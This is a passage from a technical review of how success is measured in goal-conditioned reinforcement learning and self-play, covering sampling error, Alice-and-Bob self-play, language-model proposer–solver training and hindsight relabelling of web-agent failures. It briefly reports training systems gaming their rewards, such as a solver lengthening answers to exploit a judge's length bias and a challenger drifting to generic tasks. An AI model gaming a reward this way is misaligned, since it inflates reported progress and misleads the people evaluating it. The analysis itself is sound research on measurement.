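| Robot arm and hand tasks (Plappert and colleagues) | random draws from the target distribution | same distribution | 5 |
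| JaxGCRL (Bortkiewicz and colleagues) | random draws, or a short list of places in the mazes | same distribution, except for Humanoid | 10 |
| OGBench (Park and colleagues) | 5 fixed goals per task | never commanded, but the data may contain similar states | 8, or 4 from images |
| Goal-conditioned Craftax (Matthews and colleagues) | 512 goals, or 136 in the simple version | same list | 5 |

OGBench runs 250 test episodes per checkpoint, compared with 190 for Plappert and colleagues, but spreads them over only five goals. Whether this makes its figures more precise depends on what they are meant to estimate.

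### Sampling error

If an agent attempts n independent tasks once each and succeeds at a rate p, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 30% success on 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval covers roughly two standard errors each way, from about 24% to 36%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

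The standard error is larger when comparing two agents. If both succeed about 30% of the time on separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 percentage points, and a gap of less than about 9 points could easily be luck. Giving both agents the same tasks usually helps, because a hard set then lowers both scores.

A score of zero is also uncertain, even though the formula gives an error of zero. An agent that fails all 200 tasks may still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Repeated scores of zero can therefore miss the first rare successes, which matter a good deal to a method that learns from them.

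#### Why more training runs don't fix a small task set

The formula assumes 200 separate tasks. Suppose instead that a lab picks five goals at random from a large family and runs 40 episodes on each, again 200 in total. In the worst case, the agent either always reaches a given goal or never does. The 40 repeats then add no information, and the standard error for the whole family is √(0.3 × 0.7/5), or about 20 percentage points.

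Suppose the lab trains eight agents from different random seeds and tests each one on the same five goals, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But a goal that is hard for one agent is probably hard for the others. If the lab happened to pick three easy goals out of five, all eight agents will do well, and their close agreement will make the result look reliable.

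Running extra seeds shows how much the result depends on luck in training. On one of OGBench's image-based button puzzles, for example, two methods both averaged 60%, but the standard deviation between training runs was 5 points for one and 41 for the other. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* accounts for having only five runs by multiplying the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The resulting interval is wider but still covers only the variation between runs.

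At the extreme, a test has only one goal. On CALVIN, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses a single distant goal and counts how many of its four subtasks the agent completes in order. More runs would make the result for that goal more precise but would not show how well the agent reaches other goals.

This error disappears if the designer wants exactly those five goals, because there is then no larger family of goals to estimate success on. OGBench falls between the two cases, since Park and colleagues deliberately included long and difficult goals, which are neither the complete set anyone cares about nor a random sample from it.

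Templates cause a milder version of the same problem, because tasks from one template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template supplies m tasks and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 tasks per template and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 tasks are worth about 30, and the standard error rises from 3.2 to 8.4 points. The 40 tasks from two held-out templates are worth about six, with a standard error of 19 points. A template split thus asks a better question but needs many more templates to answer it. The same caution applies to the maze-layout experiment, which computed its standard errors from 25 runs on only five layouts.

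### Reporting each goal

Designers often don't know how frequently users will ask for each goal. Suppose an arm succeeds on 90% of table goals and 20% of air goals. If 80% of requests are for the air, target success is 34%, but if 80% are for the table, it is 76%. Publishing the two separate rates lets readers apply their own proportions. (Some doubt that any fixed list of goals is the right yardstick, but that is a separate objection.)

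Success rates for single goals are less precise than the average across goals. At 50% success, the standard error is 7 points with 50 episodes per goal and 11 points with the 20 that *Planning as Descent* uses. A table of 512 goals will also contain some large gains by chance, so a lab that wants to highlight one should retest that goal with new episodes.

### A specimen table

The figures in this example are invented. A robot arm has 200 target tasks, 40 with the box on the table and 160 with it in the air, and attempts each one once at every checkpoint. During training, a goal generator chooses the commanded goals, and a relabelling program stores each episode twice, once with the commanded goal and once with the goal achieved at the end. Both the generator and the program may use any position, including those in the target tasks, so the target tasks are scored separately but not held out.

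The relabelled-goal row uses 200 goals that the lab saved from the pool at the first checkpoint, so its goal mix stays the same throughout. The ± figures are one standard error.

| Measure (invented figures) | After 10,000 episodes | After 20,000 episodes | After 30,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label success, whole buffer | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| Relabelled-goal success, 200 fresh episodes | 35% ± 3.4 | 78% ± 2.9 | 79% ± 2.9 |
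| Self-set success, last 1,000 training episodes | 30% ± 1.4 | 70% ± 1.4 | 50% ± 1.6 |
| Target success, 200 fresh episodes | 10% ± 2.1 | 11.5% ± 2.3 | 30% ± 3.2 |
| Target tasks on the table | 20 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Target tasks in the air | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 36 of 160 |

Relabelled-goal success and target success are the rows to compare, because each uses the same goals at every checkpoint. Between the first two checkpoints, relabelled-goal success rises by 43 points, while target success rises by 1.5 points, well within its error. The arm has become much better at goals it was already reaching, but it still can't lift. The designer should next check coverage, which here means whether any achieved goals are in the air. If none are, more of the same training is unlikely to help, and the designer should change the commanded goals or the starting states. If a few are, it may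 be worth continuing.

Between 20,000 and 30,000 episodes, target success rises by 18.5 points, while relabelled-goal success hardly changes. The rows for table and air goals show that the arm has learned to lift, but the saved pool dates from before the first lift and contains no goals that test lifting. Self-set success falls over the same period because the generator has started to command harder air goals. A lab that stopped training when relabelled-goal success levelled off would have stopped at 20,000 episodes and missed the lifting. A looser tolerance, easier starting states or a leak of the target tasks into training would each also raise target success without raising relabelled-goal success, so the lab should rule those out before treating the rise as progress.

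If the lab had saved only the first and last checkpoints, both measures would appear to rise together, from 35% to 79% and from 10% to 30%. This would fit the idea that practice on relabelled goals carried over to the targets, but it wouldn't establish that relabelling caused the improvement, because the generator's new commands or the additional training might have been enough. To find out, the lab would have to train the same agent without relabelling and test it on the same 200 tasks.

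## Agents that generate their own goals and tasks

Because the mix of goals changes during training, the success rate on self-set goals can rise without any learning, or fall while the agent improves, as it did in the specimen table. The direction of the error depends largely on what the goal generator is rewarded for. A generator that drifts towards easy goals raises the success rate, while one rewarded whenever the agent fails can keep the rate level or lower it even as the agent improves.

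An experiment with self-generated goals can therefore show separation or transfer, and some show both. Separation means that success on self-generated goals and success on target goals change differently during the same training. Transfer means that practice on self-generated goals raises success on target goals.

### Alice sets the goals and Bob tries to reach them

The fullest test in robotics is OpenAI's *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained two agents to control identical simulated robot arms. One agent, Alice, set goals, and the other, Bob, tried to reach them. Earlier researchers had used this method, asymmetric self-play, to supplement practice on a target task, but the OpenAI team trained Bob only on Alice's goals.

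1. Alice acts. In the experiments with blocks she has 100 steps to move them around, and the state she leaves behind becomes Bob's goal.
2. The program checks the goal. If no object has moved, or one has fallen off the table, the episode ends. Without the first check, Bob could succeed by doing nothing.
3. Bob tries to reach the goal from the state in which Alice started. He succeeds when every object is within 4 cm and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of where she left it.
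4. They repeat this until Alice has set five goals. If Bob fails one, he skips the rest, but Alice carries on.

Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses it if he knocks the object away again, and earns 5 more for completing the goal. Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. She loses 3 if an object ends up outside the area that the robot can reach and its camera can see. If all her goals are valid and inside that area, her average reward per goal is

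1 + 5(1 − s),

where s is the share of her goals that Bob reaches, counting the ones he skips as failures. Alice's reward is just self-set success turned upside down. If it stays level, Bob may be improving as fast as she is, or both may have stopped learning.

The researchers told these cases apart by pairing saved versions of Alice with saved versions of Bob. With two blocks, Bob tended to do worse against later Alices, because they set harder goals. Later Bobs did better than earlier ones against the same Alice. Using the same Alice keeps the goal distribution fixed, so the second comparison measures only Bob's competence. Bob's success against the current Alice can therefore fall while Bob improves against all the earlier ones.

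#### Alice's attempts as demonstrations

Every goal Alice sets has at least one solution, the trajectory she took to reach it. When Bob fails or skips a goal, the program copies that trajectory, writes her final state into every step as the goal, and trains Bob to imitate it. This is hindsight relabelling applied to another agent's attempt. Alice's policy takes no goal as input, so the program must add one afterwards.

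Alice may have reached the final state partly by accident, and her route may be clumsy. The program therefore ignores her trajectories for goals that Bob can already reach. The imitation term also stops making Bob more likely to copy an action once that action is 20% more likely than it was when the program collected the demonstration.

#### Four tasks that Bob never trained on

The researchers designed four holdout tasks by hand, each with one or two blocks.

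| Holdout task | What Bob has to do |
|---|---|
| Push | move the blocks to set positions and orientations, with all six faces treated alike |
| Flip | do the same with a letter on each face, so that every face must end up in the right place |
| Pick-and-place | hold one block in the air |
| Stack | put two blocks on top of each other, in the right order and at the right spot |

Neither agent trained on these tasks, but Alice could produce similar arrangements. She learned to lift several blocks at once and to build a tower while steadying it with the arm. So although the tasks were never assigned in training, they were not excluded from it.

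Bob learned all four tasks quickly. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents directly on a mixture of the holdout tasks, with and without hand-made curricula.

| Training goals | Result on the holdout tasks |
|---|---|
| Alice's goals | learned all four |
| Fixed mixture (50% push and flip, 35% pick-and-place, 15% stack) | learned nothing |
| Same tasks, with distances and rotations that grow over time | pushed and flipped one block |
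| Same tasks, with a growing share of lifting and stacking | learned nothing |
| All the curricula together | never learned to pick up or stack |

Practice on goals that the agents set themselves raised their success on the target goals more than practice on the target goals did. This is strong evidence of transfer, and it fits the coverage argument, because an untrained arm almost never stacks two blocks by chance.

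The comparison does not isolate the effect of Alice's goals, because Bob also had her demonstrations and the baselines had none. When the researchers removed the demonstrations, Bob failed every holdout task, so the goals alone were not enough, at least with this learning algorithm. A baseline that relabelled its own failures would have been useful, since it would have had some successful examples to learn from.

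The other ablations (versions with one component removed) hurt learning less. Without the limit on imitation, Bob learned to lift and stack a little more slowly, and training became unstable for a while. Training on all of Alice's trajectories, including those for goals Bob could already reach, made learning to flip noticeably unstable. With one goal per episode instead of five, learning was much slower and less steady. The researchers suggest that Bob uses the early turns of a five-goal episode to find out how the objects behave. They also tested the single-goal version on single-goal episodes, so its test differed slightly from the others.

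#### Five goals per episode

The scoring rule for five-goal episodes also affects the success rate. Plappert and colleagues divide Bob's successes by the number of goals he attempted, leaving out the ones he skipped after a failure. If Bob has an 80% chance at every goal, this gives 80%. Counting skipped goals as failures would give 54%, because he achieves 2.7 of the five on average.

The chosen formula works well when every episode is equally hard. If Bob instead always succeeds in half of the episodes and always fails in the other half, each easy episode contributes five successes and each hard one a single failure. The formula then gives 5/6, or 83%, for an agent that would reach only half of the goals if it attempted them all. How much this matters for the holdout tasks depends on how much difficulty varied between episodes.

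In a larger experiment, Alice and Bob trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes. The researchers tested Bob 100 times on each of a long list of tasks, many with objects that were not in his training. He did reasonably well on many of them, but struggled to trap rolling balls, assemble a wooden rainbow and stack more than three blocks in the right order. The researchers report each task separately, which reveals weaknesses that an average including the easier pushing tasks would have hidden.

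### Hide-and-seek

The same problem arises when two teams compete directly, even without explicit goals. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each scored step the hiders get +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite.

The agents went through six stages. At first the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

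The reward curve alone would not reveal most of this. Baker and colleagues call reward "an insufficient evaluation metric" in this setting because it doesn't distinguish teams that improve together from teams that have stagnated. Reward can also fall while agents learn. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered how to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. A rating system such as Elo, used in chess, would show whether an agent beats its earlier versions, but not whether it has learned a new skill or improved an old one.

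The researchers wrote five separate tests that use the same objects and controls as the game. They replaced the trained network's last layer, trained the network further on each test, and compared it with one trained from scratch and one that had first trained by exploring for its own sake.

| Test | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | slightly better than both alternatives |
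| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have gone behind a wall | slightly worse than the exploring agent |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as training from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly |

For the counting test, the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of the already trained network, which they kept fixed. These tests measure how much the game helps an agent to learn something else. They don't quite measure target success, because the agents practise each test before the final score.

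The shelter result is the most surprising. The hiders had played hundreds of millions of episodes of a game in which they built shelters, but this gave them no advantage when the task was to build one around a cylinder. The researchers suspect that the game skills are entangled in the network, which makes them hard to reuse.

They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Scores on the lock-and-return memory test rose with every stage, and the final agents did 20% better than the first ones. Counting was best in the first stage and then declined. On the two building tests, agents from before the first use of tools did about as well as any others. Progress in the game therefore did not consistently bring progress on outside tasks. The transfer is modest, and with three training runs for most tests, some of the small differences could be noise.

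### Language models that write their own problems

The same arrangement works with text. One copy of a language model, usually called the proposer or challenger, writes a problem, and another copy, the solver, tries to answer it. Reinforcement learning trains both copies, rewarding the proposer for problems of intermediate difficulty and the solver for correct answers.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts with only a short prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. A proposer writes problems on that topic and a solver tries to answer them. Arithmetic and algebra problems come without answers, so the method samples four answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn 1 and the others earn 0. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree, and 0 otherwise. For programming,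 the proposer writes five test cases along with the problem, and the solver's reward is the share of them that its program passes.

The researchers measured progress on outside problems with known answers, using models with about 3 billion parameters.

| Outside test | Before training | After self-play | Reward for correct format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication (4,096 problems) | 79.1% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
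| Linear equations (100 problems) | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Codeforces programming (123 problems) | 32.0% | 39.1% | not applicable |

The last column is an important control in which the solver earned reward for laying out its answer correctly, whether or not the answer was right. On linear equations, this accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained, and the remaining gain of about 5 points is not very reliable with only 100 problems. The multiplication result is much stronger. Practice on varied, self-written arithmetic problems clearly transferred to a kind of problem that the researchers had chosen separately.

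A proposer that never learned did nearly as well on multiplication (93.4%), so most of that gain didn't depend on the problems getting harder as the solver improved. The absolute scores are probably a little high, because Chen and colleagues take the best test result from 100 training steps.

### When the model also writes the answer key

Bob could fail because a simulator measured where the blocks were, and neither agent could change the measurements. By contrast, when the solver's own most common answer counts as correct, its reward measures how consistent its answers are.

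In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 training steps. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69 but kept only the 3, so it answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the sampled answers had also dropped the fraction, 235 would have been treated as correct, and a sample that kept the fraction would have received no reward.

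A hypothetical example shows when agreement and accuracy diverge. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, the solver gives its most common answer 60% of the time. Where that answer is wrong, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time. Training on majority votes then makes it always give its most common answer.

| Questions on which the favourite answer is correct | Agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
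| 70 of 100 | 60% → 100% | 51% → 70% |
| 40 of 100 | 60% → 100% | 42% → 40% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases. Accuracy rises a lot in one and falls slightly in the other. The break-even point here is about 43 questions, which is below half because training also removes the solver's occasional slips on questions where its favourite is correct. (In practice, what a solver learns on one question also affects the others, so the results won't be this tidy.)

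The proposer's reward adds to the risk because it favours questions that the solver answers inconsistently. Such questions may be usefully hard, but they may also be ambiguous or have no answer, in which case a majority vote is least trustworthy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

#### How accurate the answer key stays

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, tested whether a self-generated answer key was correct. Their challenger's reward is the same as in R-Zero, an earlier self-play system. It favours questions where about half of the solver's answers agree, and penalises repetition. After each round of training, they took 200 generated questions and had the solver vote on the answers 12 times. A stronger model proposed reference answers, which people checked and corrected.

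When the challenger had no guidance on what to ask, the share of the solver's majority answers that were correct fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. Some of that fall may come from harder questions, since the set of 200 seems to change each round. Comparing solvers within the fifth round avoids this problem because they all answered the same questions. The solver with the unguided challenger got 65%, compared with 72% for one whose challenger had a memory of past errors and 75% for one that also skipped training questions with a close vote between the top two answers.

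Scores on outside mathematics tests fell much less. An unguided solver that also skipped the close votes rose from 63.4% to 69.5% by the third round of self-play, then fell to 68.0% by the seventh. It finished well above where it started, perhaps because most of its labels were still right. Only the outside tests could show the slight decline after the third round.

Wei and colleagues' system, DiagEvo, keeps a list of the solver's recurring mistakes and writes questions to target them. It marks a mistake as "Mastered" when the solver's answers to such questions agree at least 70% of the time on average. For one mistake, a missing check, average agreement rose from 48% to 75% over three measurements. The researchers describe "Mastered" as a label for planning lessons, not a verified skill. They use outside benchmarks as evidence of progress, and DiagEvo reached 72.3% on those in mathematics.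 Although the solver practised only mathematics, its average on four general reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 33.2% to 38.8%.

Checking answers reliably doesn't guarantee more transfer if the tasks are less useful for the target. Absolute Zero, another self-play system, runs code to verify its solver's answers. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, it scores 52.8% across all nine benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero and 50.0% before training. The comparison is imperfect because Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the Absolute Zero figure from another paper, and the two systems practise on different kinds of problem.

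### A frozen challenger and a learning one

In one recent experiment, success on self-set tasks was misleading in both directions as a measure of progress. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on open-ended tasks, such as summaries and plans, that have no single correct answer. A Challenger reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task about it. A Solver, which doesn't see that document, searches for information and answers. A Judge, which is a frozen copy of the original model, reads the document, lists criteria for a good answer, and marks which ones the Solver has met.

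If the Solver's average score is g, the part of the Challenger's reward that depends on difficulty is

1 − |g − ½| / ½,

which is highest when the Solver meets half of the criteria and zero when it meets all or none. The program also discards training tasks with an average score below 0.2 or above 0.8.

The researchers compared the full method with a version that froze the Challenger after the first of three rounds. Both continued from the same first-round models, which started from Qwen3-8B.

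| Version | Share of criteria met on self-set tasks, round 1 to round 3 | Average on eight outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger keeps learning | 0.53 → 0.48 | 39.7 → 43.1 |
| Challenger frozen | 0.53 → 0.71 | 39.7 → 40.5 |

The frozen version looks better in the middle column because its Solver scored much higher, but on tasks that had become easy for it. The other Solver improved about four times as much on the outside benchmarks, while its scores in that column fell slightly. Among the language-model experiments, this is the clearest separation between the two measures, and it includes evidence of transfer.

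The Solver's marks can also stay near one half without progress. Kwan and colleagues also removed the checks that keep each task about its source document. The Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that still earned the Solver moderate marks, so the Challenger's reward stayed high. By the third round the outside average fell to 37.4, just below the untrained model's 37.7. In another version, they removed the penalty on long answers. The Judge tends to give longer answers higher marks, so the Solver's answers grew longer and the outside average fell to 32.8.

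The Judge's criteria serve as an answer key, and their quality matters more than the marking. When a smaller 4-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria, the outside average dropped by 2.8 points. Its criteria often left out specific facts from the document, so almost any answer on the topic would satisfy them. Changing the size of the model that did the marking changed the average by only 0.7 points.

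#### Transfer to short questions

SCOPE trains only on open-ended tasks, so seven benchmarks of short factual questions are a useful test of transfer. The last column shows results for models trained on about 9,000 prompts that people and stronger models prepared.

| Starting model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 3 | Prepared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 52.4% | 59.7% | 56.3% |
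| Qwen3-8B | 54.0% | 58.1% | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.0% | 42.9% | 49.2% | 48.6% |

Some of the first-round gain may come from learning to use the search tool over several turns, which the researchers say the models pick up by the end of that round. More than half of the OLMo gain came after the first round, as did slightly more than half of the Qwen2.5 gain and slightly less than half of the Qwen3 gain.

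To find out what the later rounds added, the researchers combined the search results of one Qwen3 checkpoint with the answer-writing of another. On HotpotQA, where a question requires several connected facts, third-round searches raised the first-round score by 3.6 points and third-round answer-writing raised it by 0.9. On simpler questions, searching added 0.6 points and answer-writing added 2.7. Both skills had improved, and both are useful outside the tasks that the Challenger wrote. However, the new tasks are fairly similar to those, since the Solver still has to look things up and use what it finds.

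### Harder versions of old problems

Another way to generate tasks is to modify existing ones. *BenchEvolver* (2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and Tsinghua University, describes a system that makes programming problems harder once a model can solve them. The system first changes the reference solution so that the old method no longer works, then writes a new problem statement and tests to match. It runs the new solution to get the expected outputs, and a slow brute-force solver written from the statement alone helps catch mistakes. The system generates its own answer key, but a solver can't make a wrong answer count as correct by repeating it.

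The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, both to write the harder problems and to learn from them. They started with 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and generated variants only of those the model had solved in all five attempts. The system kept a variant only if it lowered the model's success rate without reducing it to zero. A lab that replaced the old problems with these variants would see the model's success rate in training fall from near 100% without any change in the model.

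They then trained the model in three ways: on the 880 original problems, on 586 evolved ones, and on both sets together. Two of the three tests are public sets of human-written problems. The third is a set of evolved problems written by a different model, Gemini-3-Flash.

| Test | Before training | Original problems | Evolved problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 Hard (80 problems) | 40.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
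| LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy (96 problems) | 64.6% | 70.8% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Evolved problems by Gemini-3-Flash (35 problems) | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.2% | 37.3% |

Training on evolved problems alone raised all three scores, so learning from self-generated tasks transfers to human-written ones. Training on evolved problems alone gave the best score on the evolved test, but the mixture did best on both public tests.

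That reversal is weak evidence of a separation. The two recipes differ by 0.9 points on the evolved test, which has only 35 problems, and by 1.1 points on each public test. Each score is the highest point on a training curve, averaged over two runs. The mixture also contained far more problems than either set alone, which may partly explain its lead on the public tests.

Practice on evolved problems led to higher scores than practice on the original problems, by 4.6 points on the evolved test but by only 2.5 and 1.0 points on the two public tests. A lab that reported only the evolved test would be right that its new problems helped, but would probably overstate how much they helped with problems that people write.

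## Relabelled trajectories in the training of language-instructed agents

When an agent follows written instructions, a language model usually writes the relabelled goal. The model works out what the agent achieved and phrases it as a request, and then a judge, often a second model, checks whether the trajectory fulfils it. Either step can go wrong, so a relabelled trajectory is no longer certain to be a success.

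The simplest way to relabel a trajectory is to delete from the task whatever the agent failed to do. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each web task into constraints, such as a city, a date and a number of guests, and uses two language models to check whether the agent met each one. In the paper's example, an agent had to find a hotel in New Orleans for three people on 8 February. It got only the city and the date right, so the task became a search for hotels in New Orleans on that date.

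Of 150,000 trajectories, about 16,000 met every constraint. Keeping any trajectory that met at least one constraint, and cutting it off at its best point, gave about 65,000. This raised the usable share from 11% to 43% with no change in the agent that produced the trajectories. A smaller model trained on this data completed 29.9% of the tasks in a separate booking test and met 60.2% of their constraints. On Hilton's website it met a third of the constraints but completed no tasks. A test that dropped unmet constraints, as the training labels do, would have counted many of those failures as successes.

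Hindsight can be used without changing the goal. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the outcome to decide which actions deserve credit but leaves the reward unchanged, so a trajectory that misses its original goal still counts as a failure.

### How AgentHER relabels a failure

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) tests relabelling on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on test versions of websites such as Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. Ding set aside 200 tasks for testing and used the other 612 to collect 3,000 failed and 500 successful trajectories from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model deliberately chosen to be weak. Each failed trajectory goes through four stages.

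1. Detect the failure. The program classifies what went wrong. It discards runs with nothing to salvage and runs with major errors, such as invented observations.
2. Extract the outcome. It lists what the agent found or did, using only facts from the recorded observations.
3. Write and check a new goal. One model, gpt-4o-mini, writes a request that the trajectory would fulfil. Another, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks the request against the trajectory. Both must be confident enough, and the program tries up to three times.
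4. Package the data. Some training examples teach the model to imitate the trajectory when given the new goal. Others teach it that the trajectory fits the new goal better than the original one.

The program accepted 2,144 new goals, or 71.5% of the failures. If no attempt passes both the model that wrote the goal and the second judge, the program can accept a goal that only the first model approved, at four-fifths of the usual confidence threshold.

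One of Ding's worked examples seems to contain a mistake that both judges missed. The agent had to list the user's open GitLab issues that had gone 30 days without an update. It retrieved 11 open issues, filtered them for recent updates, got eight, and reported eight open issues, none of them stale. The relabelled goal asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11, but its final answer mentions only eight. The other three were apparently stale, so the original request had an answer, though Ding treats it as having none. A model that imitates this example would learn to retrieve the full list but report only part of it.

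The goal-writer is instructed to make the new goal as complex as the original, but in both worked examples the new goal leaves out the condition that caused the failure. In one, a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant that is open late on Sundays and has vegan menus becomes a request for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu.

### Valid labels and held-out success

Three doctoral students checked a sample of the relabelled pairs without seeing the original goals. Both judges had accepted 137 of these pairs, and the students found 133 of them (97.1%) valid. The table shows this figure alongside the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Ding trained on the data.

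| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled relabelled pairs that people judged valid | 97.1% |
| Held-out tasks completed before training | 8.2% |
| Held-out tasks completed after training on successes only | 17.8% |
| Held-out tasks completed after training with relabelled failures as well | 26.5% |

Success on the held-out tasks more than tripled, but the trained agent still fails almost three tasks in four. The program marks every accepted pair as a success, so label success among those pairs is 100%, and the 97.1% is the share of those marks that are correct. This figure doesn't measure the trained agent's skill, because a different model produced the trajectories.

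More accurate labels did make a better agent, up to a point.

| Version of AgentHER | Invalid labels | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Two different judges | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Two different judges, imitation only | 2.9% | 24.0% |

Adding the second judge halved the errors and raised success by 0.8 points, which is one or two tasks out of 200. The version in the last row has the same labels but leaves out the examples that compare the new goal with the old one, and its success rate is 2.5 points lower.

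### What the extra data explain

Relabelling gives the model more trajectories as well as new goals, and the extra trajectories alone might help. Ding ran several controls for this, again with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Held-out success | Gain over the untrained model | Gain left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% | 5.7 points | 12.6 points |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 9.6 points | 8.7 points |
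| Failures with random prompts | 20.4% | 12.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Relabelled failures, no confidence threshold | 22.3% | 14.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Full method | 26.5% | 18.3 points | none |

Training on failures under their original goals accounts for less than a third of the total gain. Ding doesn't make clear whether this control also included the 500 successes. If it did, adding unrelabelled failures lowered success from 17.8% to 13.9%. If it didn't, some of the 12.6-point gap is due to the missing successes.

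The random prompts are a harder test for the method. A goal unrelated to the trajectory should teach the model very little about following instructions, yet training with random prompts beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points. That is 30% of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain over the same baseline. The other 6.1 points seem to depend on goals that match what the agent did. Ding writes that random prompts harm performance, which is true only in comparison with the full method.

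It is also odd that random prompts did so much better than the original goals, which are at least related to what the agent was trying to do. The two controls probably differ in other ways, such as whether the program first discards the worst failures, so the 30% figure is rough.

Without the confidence threshold, the method loses 4.2 points, about half of its advantage over training on successes, so that part of the advantage depends on filtering. The loss occurs even though removing the threshold gives the model more examples to train on.

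### Later rounds and the shift in goals

Ding then let the trained model collect its own failures, relabelled them, and trained it again on everything so far.

| Round | Source of new failures | New failures | Share accepted | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 3,000 | 71.5% | 26.5% |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B after round 1 | 2,500 | 68.4% | 27.9% |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-7B after round 2 | 2,000 | 66.0% | 28.2% |

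As the agent's success on target goals rose, the program could relabel a smaller share of its failures. Ding attributes this to a better agent failing in ways that are harder to relabel. Anyone who used that share to track progress would have concluded that the agent was getting worse.

The gain after the first round is 1.7 points, or three to four tasks. Some of it may come from having more data of any kind. When Ding used 5,000 failures from GPT-3.5-turbo in a single round, success reached 27.2%, compared with 27.9% for the 5,500 failures accumulated by round 2. The difference is one or two tasks, which is too small to show that an agent learns more from its own failures.

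Ding also examined how relabelling changed the goals in the training data. Sorted by meaning into 18 clusters, the goals of the 500 successes covered 11 clusters and the relabelled goals covered 14. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets was 0.31. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base 2, when they don't overlap at all, so 0.31 is a substantial shift. But it doesn't show that the goals moved towards the target, because Ding doesn't compare the relabelled goals with the 200 held-out tasks. The divergence would also be a poor way to detect target goals missing from the achieved distribution, because it stays finite when KL(target || achieved) becomes infinite.

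### How new the held-out tasks were

The collection and test sets share no tasks, but they use the same websites. Ding balanced them by category and doesn't mention splitting them by template. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) says the full WebArena set contains "many similar tasks" and tests on a selection of 165 instead. If every task had two near-copies among the 812, a random split like Ding's would put at least one of them in the collection set 94% of the time. Some held-out tasks may therefore differ from the collection tasks only in a name or a date.

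Ding reports 27.8% success on all 812 tasks. If that figure includes the same 200 held-out test tasks, success on the 612 collection tasks was about 28.2%, barely higher than on the test tasks. Either the agent learned skills that carry over to new tasks, or the test tasks closely resemble the collection tasks.

A transfer test helps decide between these. Ding trained Qwen2.5-7B on the WebArena data and tested it on ToolBench, where an agent completes tasks by calling online services. The model scored 44.6% before training, 57.1% after training with successes only, and 66.6% after training with relabelled failures. Near-copies of WebArena tasks can't explain this result. The 66.6% is almost suspiciously high, since training on ToolBench's own successes gave only 61.2%.

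AgentHER is a single-author preprint, so replication would be especially valuable. It reports a spread of less than half a point across training seeds, which does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 200 tasks.

### Relabelling for a knowledge base

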